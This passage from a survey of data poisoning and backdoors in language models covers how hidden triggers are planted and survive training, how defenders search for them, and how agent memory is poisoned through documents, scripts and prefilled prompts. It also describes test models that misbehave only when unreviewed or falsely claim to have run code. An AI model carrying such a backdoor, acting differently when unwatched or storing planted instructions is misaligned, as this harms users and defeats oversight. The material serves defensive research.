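Here *K* is the number of poisoned examples, *M* is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and *a* is much smaller than *c*. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The first two figures are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the match does not test the theory. The theory also doesn't explain why enough poison can work without clean data, as it did in Gemma-3.

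Unrelated clean data behaved roughly as the formula predicts. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German backdoor disappeared. In the cheating experiment, however, general instruction data still raised the misalignment rate from 6.7% to 9.7%. Unrelated data can weaken the effect of matching data already in the mix, but it does not cancel it out.

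Dilution is a doubtful defence against this kind of poison. The NSA and its partner agencies advise outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones, which may help against a general bias, but carefully matched clean examples could supply the contrast that a backdoor needs. Fine-tuning a trial model on a suspect batch and looking for bad behaviour is also unreliable, because the batch could pass that test and still plant a backdoor once the developer combines it with other data. The developer therefore has to test a model trained on the final mixture.

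One possible countermeasure is to remove the feature that sets the poisoned examples apart. Removing the names from all examples, poisoned and clean, reduced the German rate to zero in all nine settings tested, including some where it had exceeded 90%. The researchers suggest that, before mixing data from several sources, developers standardise templates and tags that reveal an example's source or model. They have not tested this as a defence, and it requires the developer to guess what kind of feature the trigger is.

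The evidence comes from fine-tuning two small open models, mostly with the Michael trigger, and does not cover pretraining. The effect also needed a minimum amount of poison, about 500 examples among 100,000 clean ones for Qwen3-8B, and it faded when training batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. All but one of the language model experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning to which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning. The one exception gives this some support. When Clarke and colleagues updated all the weights of Gemma-3, the model learned the trait but in most runs lost it later in training.

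### A planted answer that is missing from the data

A defender who knows an attacker's exact trigger and intended response may still find neither in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt without training them on either. They planted other text instead, chosen because it changes a model's weights in much the same way as the secret prompt and response would.

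Their purpose was benign. The owner of a data set could plant such text before publishing, then check whether someone else's model had trained on it. The owner enters the secret prompt and counts how many tokens of the secret response are among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The response is random, so if the model never saw the data, each token has only about a 20 in 49,000 chance of being counted. With less than 0.005% of its training tokens poisoned, a model of 1.4 billion parameters scored so high that the probability of doing so by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poison did not noticeably change the model's scores on standard benchmarks.

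The same method could plant something harmful, and it would defeat a defence that scans data for known bad outputs or stops a model from repeating its training text. A general filter would still catch the poison, because the planted text was a jumble of unrelated words. An off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of it as low quality, and a perplexity filter would also have removed it. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that further work could make the poison less conspicuous. So far, the method hides the poison's content but not its presence, whereas Phantom Transfer hides both.

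### Questioning the poisoned models

Poisoning that can't be detected in the training data may still be detectable in the trained model. Draganov and colleagues ran three audits on models with the pro-Reagan attitude, using an unpoisoned Gemma-3 as a control. In the first, they asked the model direct questions, such as what it was loyal to, and GPT-5 judged whether the answers suggested tampering. In the second, they supplied the opening words of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish. The third used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the audited model at length and another scores the conversation.

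Direct questioning worked best. The judge flagged a problem in 100% of evaluations of the poisoned models and 30% of evaluations of the control, a high false alarm rate for a developer who tests many models. It was much worse at identifying the problem, mentioning Reagan in 40% of evaluations of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma-3, and none of those of the other two models. Supplying the opening words gave mixed results, and Petri's scores barely separated poisoned models from the clean one.

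The researchers also made a version with a trigger, in which a model favours Catholicism when the prompt mentions Reagan. It survived the oracle judge and paraphrasing, and direct questioning mostly missed it:

| Model with the triggered version | Direct questioning: share of evaluations judged "off" |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 0% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma-3 (control) | 10% |

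Only Gemma-3 stood out, and the judge's explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism in any evaluation. The questions did not contain the trigger. The control was also a Gemma-3 model, so the other three models had no clean versions of their own for comparison. Draganov and colleagues suggest that auditors should also examine a model's internals, such as by comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning.

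## Testing a trained model for a hidden backdoor

Sometimes the finished model is all a defender has. A company may download a model that strangers have fine-tuned, or an auditor may examine one whose training data the attacker has deleted. A valid signature shows only who released the model. According to *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), such a defender can realistically expect to have the model's weights and some idea of which behaviour would be alarming, such as answering dangerous requests. The defender has no training data, no clean version of the model for comparison and no knowledge of the trigger, and cannot be sure that there is a backdoor.

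### Why benchmark scores miss a backdoor

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data can survive the rest of an agent's training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Using only clean data, they then fine-tuned the models on general instructions and command-line tasks, trained them on safety examples to favour the better of two answers, and finally applied reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with checkable results. The finished agent turned users' requests into terminal commands, and the backdoor was meant to make it issue a command chosen by the attacker.

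The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a normal request from someone who works there. They gave each agent about 1,000 new prompts containing the trigger, ran each one 32 times, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 attempts included the attacker's command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives the results for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs.

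| Model size | Company path: any of 32 attempts | Company path: single attempts | Rare string: any of 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Some prompts set off the backdoor much more easily than others. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²). The measured share was 10.5%, so the successes came from a small group of prompts. A tester is therefore likely to learn more by trying many different prompts than by repeating a few.

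The attack success rate rose with model size for both triggers and did not level off. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test this. The trend is based on three small models, and results varied widely between runs. With the company path, success rates in the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24% to 84%.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. On 300 terminal tasks without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in 0.0% of attempts. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished poisoned agents chose the right first word of a terminal command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern in agents with backdoors planted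 during post-training. Those agents made a malicious tool call on more than 99% of triggered requests and almost never on other requests, and their accuracy was close to normal.

This backdoor needed much more poison than the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% amounts to roughly 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, none of their five test runs produced an agent that issued the command. With 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in the one 4-billion-parameter model they tested. An attacker may therefore have to get far more text past the filters to plant an action than to plant gibberish.

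### When clean post-training removes a backdoor

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor appeared more often after clean fine-tuning. With the company path, the largest model's any-of-32 rate rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after fine-tuning, and it stayed above 90% through the two later stages. They attribute the low initial rate to the chat format, which a pretrained model has not yet learned. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the problem.

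Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, got the opposite result with a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which showed the model refusing a harmful request. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean data then cut that rate to near zero at every model size, whether they used DPO, which learns directly from pairs of answers, or PPO, which first trains a separate reward model to score answers.

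The content of the clean data probably explains much of the difference. Both teams took their preference data from the same collection of safety examples, which train a model to refuse harmful requests. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor switched off such refusals. The examples do not cover which command to issue when a request mentions a certain file path. The correction that Souly and colleagues tested also targeted the planted behaviour.

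Hu and colleagues also used thousands of times more poison, and they suggest that pretraining can teach the link between trigger and command as a fact, which later training in tool use does not correct. Their preference training was gentler, with a learning rate one fifth of that in Sanderson and colleagues' DPO runs. Neither team varied these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown. Clean post-training seems good at removing a known type of misbehaviour but poor at removing one that nobody thought to train against.

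An attack success rate near zero does not prove that a backdoor is gone. Sanderson and colleagues also ran PPO with poisoned preference data, at a level that had almost no effect on a model without an earlier backdoor. The attack success rate rose sharply again in the larger models that already had a backdoor, but not in the smallest model. A clean DPO stage before the poisoned PPO largely prevented this. A developer who continues training a model on outside data should therefore repeat the tests afterwards.

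### Searching for the trigger

A defender who finds the trigger can easily demonstrate the backdoor. To measure how often defenders can find it, Hughes and colleagues released roughly 800 models with known backdoors, made by fine-tuning six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They also trained clean models for comparison. Depending on the version, the backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, reply in a very negative tone or speak badly of a named person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase giving the year, a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden, Gen Z slang and any mention of the targeted person.

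They compared four ways of searching. The simplest, a token look-up, has four steps:

1. Collect about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and add the planted trigger.
2. Insert each candidate into about 150 test prompts, in the position the trigger had during training.
3. Measure how often the model shows the unwanted behaviour with each candidate.
4. Rank the candidates by this rate and check whether the trigger stands out.

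The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it ranked first and produced answers to harmful requests 97% of the time. Some failures occurred because the model had barely learned the backdoor. The strongest backdoor for a negative tone worked on only 5% of triggered prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

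The other three methods build a trigger instead of choosing one from a list. They start with a short string and repeatedly swap tokens, using the model's gradients to find swaps that make the unwanted behaviour more likely. None of them ever recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

These figures overstate what the look-up would achieve in practice, because the researchers put the real trigger on the list and tested it in the right position. A real defender could try every token in the vocabulary, which has about 152,000 tokens in the models that Hu and colleagues trained. With 150 prompts per token, a full search would take about 23 million answers, which is a lot of computation but possible. A two-token trigger has about 23 billion possible combinations, too many for a full search.

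False detections are a further problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical random token produced answers to harmful requests 53% of the time. In the Qwen3-4B model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. Elsewhere, the trigger ranked only 23rd in one model and 345th in another. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to mislead is suspicious in itself. A developer might well decide not to use it, but its weakness alone does not show that anyone poisoned it.

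To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers looked inside the model. They measured how strongly a change in the prompt alters the influence of the weights on refusal, and called this quantity *σ*₁. A backdoor trigger seems to route the model around its refusal mechanism, which lowers *σ*₁. For each candidate *c*, they calculated

*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*₁(prompt with *c*) / *σ*₁(prompt without *c*)

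Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. The paper gives no exact rates for this step, and its description of the method sets the cutoff at 0.70 instead of 0.80, so it is hard to say how well the filter would work on a new model.

Two side effects of the backdoors could help a defender. A model trained to react to phrases for Joe Biden also reacted to phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time, so a search can succeed without the exact phrase. Some backdoors also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 points. Hughes and colleagues recommend watching for such shifts, but they measured them against clean models fine-tuned on otherwise identical data, which a defender in the position they describe would not have.

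### Reconstructing the trigger from memorised text

Microsoft's security researchers developed a scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger without a list of candidates or any knowledge of the unwanted behaviour. It relies on a finding in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) that models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that planted them. The scanner first prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format, which often makes the model reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. It then picks out short strings that stand out in this text, scores each one for signs of a trigger, and returns a ranked list (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026).

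One sign of a backdoor appears in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next token. A trigger draws attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Another sign is that the output becomes much less random, because the model gives the attacker's fixed response when it could otherwise have continued in many ways. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner does not have to recover the whole string.

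According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a scanner that flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies.

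Microsoft recommends the scanner as one component of a wider defence. It needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Triggers made of topics or styles appear much harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor that reacted to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internals to identify triggers based on meaning, starting from the known bad behaviour. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

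### Comparing a model with the one it came from

Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase. In task-level poisoning, the model inserts the attacker's content whenever it does a certain kind of task, such as writing a short verse. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) point out in *Localize-and-Detect* that methods for reconstructing a trigger do not directly apply here, because they assume that a particular word or sequence of words sets off the behaviour.

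One test compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. A program gives both models the same text and measures how much their predictions for the next token differ on each of 141 kinds of task. It then samples answers from both models on the three tasks with the largest differences and searches for wording that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the base model's. If such wording appears in at least 60% of the answers to a task, the program classifies the fine-tuned model as poisoned.

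Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models. They report that stronger attacks were easier to detect and that clean models produced few false positives. The auditor needs no weights or training data, but does need the base model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. The base model must also be clean, because if the poison entered during pretraining, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, both models would carry it and the comparison could miss it.

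### Probing the model's activations

A defender with the weights can also look for a backdoor in the model's activations while it processes a prompt. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic researchers had deliberately given backdoors that survived safety training.

The probe needs no example of the trigger. As *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) explains, the defender records the model's activations on a generic set of prompts that contrast aligned with misaligned behaviour. The average for one group minus the average for the other gives a direction *v*. The score of a new prompt *x* is the projection of its activations *h*(*x*) on that direction:

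score(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

Such probes separated prompts that would trigger the sleeper agents' backdoors from those that would not, with an AUROC above 0.99. But these models were built for research, and the result may depend on how they represent their own misbehaviour. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), probes rely on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs. A model trained to treat the harmful behaviour as correct might show no such conflict.

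A probe also reacts only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it cannot show that a model is clean before release unless the tests happen to include the trigger. It is more useful as a monitor while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors models fine-tuned with LoRA this way. On 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean prompts, it rejected 98.5% of the triggered ones and let through 96.6% of the clean ones. If one request in a million contained a trigger, the monitor would block about 34,000 clean requests for each triggered one. Filters on web-scale data have the same problem.

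Researchers can also study a known backdoor with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), individual features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in models backdoored to switch from English to French or German. Some of these features did not control the switch, so suppressing a feature that responds to a trigger may not disable the backdoor.

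### Fine-tuning a small share of the parameters

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for a hidden behaviour without searching for its trigger. They reason that a model that already misbehaves in some rare situation needs less training to misbehave everywhere than one that has never misbehaved.

The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, with no trigger, and fine-tunes the model on them for about 100 steps. Only a random fraction *p* of the trainable parameters may change. Another language model then scores how strongly the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour on new prompts. Because some behaviours are harder to learn than others, the auditor divides this score by the score after fine-tuning all the trainable parameters:

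*R* = score with fraction *p* / score with all parameters

A high *R* at a small *p* suggests that the behaviour was already in the model. The result means little without controls, because any model can learn the behaviour if enough parameters change, and no model learns much if too few do. The auditor therefore repeats the procedure on similar models thought not to have the behaviour, or on the same model with examples of unrelated behaviours.

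In the first experiment, the researchers trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt stated that nobody would review their answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Five control models behaved well under the same prompts. Ten prompting techniques meant to expose hidden behaviour did not distinguish the two groups. After fine-tuning of 5% of the parameters, however, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs. The later experiments used models built by other people, including two open models whose behaviours nobody had deliberately planted.

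| Model | Hidden behaviour | Control | Share of parameters that separated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen3-8B models | Misbehaving when nobody reviews the answers | The same model trained to behave well | 3–10% for most behaviours |
| Seven Qwen3-14B models from AuditBench, a set of test models | Various, such as inventing citations | The original Qwen3-14B | 10–20% |
| Gemma3-27b-it | Expressions of distress in long conversations | Two models of similar size | 15–25% |
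| Gemma3-27b-it | The same | Answering in Greek, or with constant references to birds | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code | Lashing out at users, or recommending hard drugs | 5–10% |

In the Qwen3.6 test, *R* at 5% was 0.64 for the false claims about running code and 0.00 for both control behaviours. In the AuditBench test, the examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour, which matters for backdoors because an auditor is unlikely to guess exactly what an attacker has planted.

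The right share of parameters varied from test to test, so an auditor has to try several values. One behaviour, leaving a list of tasks unfinished, was hard to bring out even in the model that had it. Kane and colleagues chose the AuditBench models partly because they clearly showed their hidden behaviour, which favours the method. They report no false positive or false negative rates and did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

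None of the tested models had learned its behaviour from poisoned pretraining data, so it is unknown whether the method would detect a backdoor like the one in Hu and colleagues' agents. An auditor would also need examples of each behaviour being tested. A positive result means the behaviour is probably present but does not identify the trigger, so the developer would still not know which inputs to block.

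## Checking what an agent writes to memory

An agent whose model has passed every test can still do harm if the notes in its memory are false. Checking a note when it is written to memory is the earliest chance to stop a false one, and what the check can detect depends on how the note got there.

### What starts a write and what decides its content

Dash and colleagues compare the four ways agents write to memory by what starts the write and what determines the stored words. When an agent obeys an explicit request to remember something, the request controls both. The request may come from a web page instead of the user, because a language model receives instructions and content as one stream of text with no firm boundary between them.

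In the other three cases the model chooses the words. Under a standing instruction to save useful things, often as vague as "save relevant or important information", anything the agent reads can trigger a write. Prompts for automatic summaries rarely tell the model to treat the user's words differently from those of a web page. When an agent turns a finished task into a procedure, the trigger is something that happened during the task, such as a correction from the user or recovery from an error. A false procedure can do the most damage, because the agent carries out its steps. Some agents also refine their own procedures and treat every run without an error as confirmation, so a bad step can become more entrenched with use.

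Agents typically store whatever the model decides to write, without checking it. Dash and colleagues divide the attacks that exploit this by whether the text contains anything a detector could recognise. Strong-signal attacks contain recognisable patterns. They may order the agent to remember something, make such an order depend on the user's next ordinary reply, or repeat a claim so often that a summary keeps it. Weak-signal attacks read like legitimate content, such as a false fact, an invented record of a past success, or a task with a bad step that the agent saves as a procedure. For example, a network guide states that staff normally re-enter their passwords at a certain address, and the agent saves this as company policy even though the guide contains no instructions to the agent.

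### How often poisoned notes get in

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 poisoned test cases. In each case, an agent does an ordinary task, such as handling files or email, with poisoned material. A language model then judges whether any entry in the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction. In a new session, the researchers ask a related question and check whether the stored entry influences the agent's behaviour. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

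In the table, "stored" is the share of cases in which the poison entered memory, and "used" is the share of stored entries that influenced the later session.

| Attack | Signal | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to remember | Strong | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Order that depends on the user's reply | Strong | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
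| Repeated claim that a summary keeps | Strong | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact | Weak | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented past success | Weak | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Bad step in a saved procedure | Weak | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an attack works from start to finish. For the order that depends on the user's reply, that chance is about 71% on HERMES and 9% on OpenClaw.

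Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the design of their memory. HERMES saves more freely, starts condensing its memory at only 2,200 characters, and puts its stored notes into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages) at the start of every session. OpenClaw looks at its long-term memory only when it decides to search it. A developer can reduce the risk without a detector by narrowing what the agent may store and when it reads its notes. However, the agent will then remember less, and free use of memory helps agents with long tasks.

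The results come from a single model. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers placed the poisoned text directly in the prompt, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it. Rates in real use could be higher or lower.

### Detectors made for prompt injection

Poisoned text often reaches memory through prompt injection, so a developer might expect a prompt-injection detector to cover both. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on MPBench's attacks and on harmless inputs:

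| Detector | Detection rate, all attacks | Strong-signal attacks | Weak-signal attacks | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 84% | 43% | 1% |

DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as poisoned ones. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its judge, was clearly the best, but it missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning lowered its detection rate to 62%. Retraining helped PIGuard catch 47% of weak-signal attacks, but its false positive rate rose to 5%.

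These detectors look for commands, and a false statement about the company's network contains none. Dash and colleagues conclude that a check must compare a proposed entry with what the agent is authorised to store, which systems it may contact and what it may do. They also recommend recording where each entry came from and keeping outside content separate from the user's words when the agent writes a summary. They have not tested these measures.

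### Two cases in real products

A write to memory can bypass the agent altogether, as the vulnerability that Cisco's researchers found in Claude Code shows. The security non-profit OWASP calls it MemoryTrap in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. According to Cisco, the user asked Claude Code to set up a downloaded project, and the agent offered to install the packages the project needed. Once the user agreed, a script in the project overwrote the agent's memory files for every project on the computer. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of those files into its system prompt, where the model treated them as authoritative.

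The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. They then planted bad security advice. When asked where to keep a secret access key, the agent recommended writing it into the project's shared source code and gave no warning.

In Claude Code 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. This reduces the memories' authority but does not stop a script from altering the files. Anthropic holds that Claude Code fully trusts the user's account, including scripts running under it, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. A check on what the agent writes would not have caught this attack, because the script wrote directly to disk. Comparing the files with a hash taken after the agent's last legitimate write would have revealed the change.

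Microsoft reported "Summarize with AI" buttons that prefill a request to remember the company behind the button. The request arrives as if the user had typed it, so a check that trusts the user's messages and distrusts web pages would let it through. The longest of these prompts tried to store whole passages of advertising copy.

Microsoft says it has added protections to its Copilot assistant and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occur. It advises security teams to search email, chat messages and records of clicked links for links that open an AI assistant with prefilled text containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search can find attempts to poison memory but cannot show whether an assistant stored anything. Users can check the assistant's memory settings and delete entries they do not recognise, although an entry that sounds like an ordinary preference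 is easy to overlook.

### Telling the model what not to save

The simplest write-time check is an instruction to the model itself. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of this check. The researchers paired 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories about the user. Of these, 500 were meant to change what the assistant says, for instance by inventing a preference for a brand, and 200 to change what it does with its tools. The researchers inserted into each document an instruction to save its false memory, then had an assistant answer an ordinary question about the document. An attempt counted as successful if the assistant stored a memory with the intended meaning.

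Without any defence, the four models with the highest rates stored 95% to 99.8% of the memories meant to change conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro stored 88.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. Claude stored only 6.5% of the memories meant to change actions, while the other five models stored 67% to 97%.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried having a separate model, the memory manager, decide what to save. The manager sees the user's question and the assistant's answer but not the document, so the false memory must first appear in the answer. Injection rates for the memories meant to change conversation fell to between 54% and 86%, except for Claude, where the rate was 14%. When five managers processed the same conversations, they stored between 24% and 64% of the false memories. The main experiments used the most permissive of the five.

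The researchers then tested four defences on the design in which the assistant saves its own memories:

- a short warning at the end of the system prompt, telling the model not to update memory on the strength of outside content
- a longer warning that a program had improved by trial and error
- markers around each document that label it as untrusted, followed by a reminder
- the short warning and the markers together

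The program produced the longer warning by testing candidate texts, with a language model analysing the failures and proposing revisions. The final text tells the model to save something only if the user asks for it in a message they typed.

Each cell below gives the injection rate for the 500 memories meant to change conversation. The first figure is for the original attack, and the second is for an adaptive attacker who had access to the defended prompt while preparing the attack.

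| Model | No defence | Short warning | Improved warning | Markers | Short warning and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8 / 93.2% | 0.0 / 2.6% | 69.6 / 84.0% | 16.0 / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6 / 90.4% | 1.2 / 15.2% | 4.6 / 4.8% | 1.8 / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0 / 6.6% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.2% |
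| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6 / 98.8% | 6.2 / 64.6% | 4.8 / 3.2% | 3.4 / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4 / 96.6% | 0.4 / 25.2% | 78.8 / 67.4% | 68.2 / 56.4% |

Claude and Gemini stored almost nothing under the improved warning or the combined defence. No single defence worked on all the other models. The improved warning was best for GPT-5.4, but on Kimi the adaptive attacker raised the injection rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. Markers worked well on Kimi and GPT-5.5 but poorly on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. On DeepSeek, even the best defence let one in four of the adaptive attacker's attempts succeed. Nobody tested the improved warning together with the markers, which is the obvious next step.

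The adaptive attack was sometimes weaker than the original, as with DeepSeek under markers. Its results therefore don't show the worst case, since a real attacker could try both attacks.

Pulipaka and colleagues also made 70 direct requests to remember something, to check that the warnings did not stop the assistant from saving what users wanted saved. Under either warning, every model saved a memory for at least 98.6% of the requests, and across all models 95% of the requests produced a memory that matched what the user had asked for. However, the improved warning forbids the assistant to save anything on its own initiative, so an assistant that normally learns preferences from conversation would lose that ability. The researchers tested only explicit requests, so they did not measure this loss.

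The figures also depend on how a product presents documents and memory to the model. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory in a setup modelled on ChatGPT, but fewer in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's products. The researchers reconstructed these setups from publicly circulated system prompts. They also took some attacks that had already succeeded and tried them on the live chat products. Of 25 attacks on each product, 24 worked on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. This confirms that the weakness exists in real products, but it doesn't reliably show how often attacks succeed, because the researchers chose ones that had already worked.

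When Claude stored nothing in the conversation tests, it openly refused the planted instruction in 42% of cases, while the other models did so in 4% or fewer. Most of the other models just answered the question. Ignoring the instruction silently protects the memory, but the user does not learn that the document is hostile and may open it again with another assistant.

When the user raised a related subject, the memory manager retrieved the stored false memory 90% to 98% of the time. Retrieved memories influenced the conversation in 42% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, and the agent's actions in 60% to 89%. Both rates were much lower for unrelated subjects. The full attack, from planted document to changed answer, worked in 41% to 74% of related conversations on the five models for which the researchers calculated it.

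### Scanning documents before the agent reads them

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested a scanner, a separate model that reads each document before the assistant does. The scanner outputs the opening and closing words of any planted instruction it finds, so a program can remove the instruction and keep the rest of the document. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, detected at least 99.9% of the planted instructions and located 96% to 99% of them. None of the scanners flagged any harmless document. Smaller models did worse, and one with about 2 billion parameters detected only 68% to 86%.

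These results are better than those of any detector on MPBench, but the scanner had an easier task. Every test document contained a planted instruction in one of 20 fixed forms, half of them aimed at memory, so the results do not cover false facts planted without an instruction. The researchers also did not test the scanner against their own stronger attack or an adaptive attacker.

Developers with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations. Pulipaka and colleagues recorded the activations of six open models as they processed 125 clean documents and the same documents with a planted instruction, then trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart. The best single-layer classifier for each model reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, and classifiers that combined four layers often exceeded 0.95.

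An agent reads many more clean documents than poisoned ones, so even a classifier with an AUROC of 0.95 can raise too many false alarms or miss many poisoned documents. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents catches only about half of the poisoned ones. A classifier built for one model performed at about chance level on another (AUROC of 0.48 to 0.54). Mathematically aligning the two models' activations raised the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.85. The training examples all came from the same attack, so it is unknown whether the classifiers would recognise a different one.

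### Scoring the proposed entry

A check can also wait until the agent has proposed an entry and then examine the entry together with its source. Faizan suggests storing each memory as a record that includes its source, its date, whether the user has confirmed it and a risk score. The score takes the reputation of the source into account and adds points for four warning signs:

| Warning sign | Points |
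|---|---|
| The content asks for lasting effect, with phrases such as "from now on" | 30 |
| It introduces a contact, web domain or supplier that the organisation has not met before | 30 |
| It contradicts an existing entry | 40 |
| It concerns a sensitive subject, such as payments, suppliers or security contacts | 20 |

The note that named ABC Travel Support as the official emergency booking provider would get 30 points for naming an unfamiliar supplier and 20 for its subject. If the memory already named the company's own travel portal, the contradiction would add 40. The system would then reject the note, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user.

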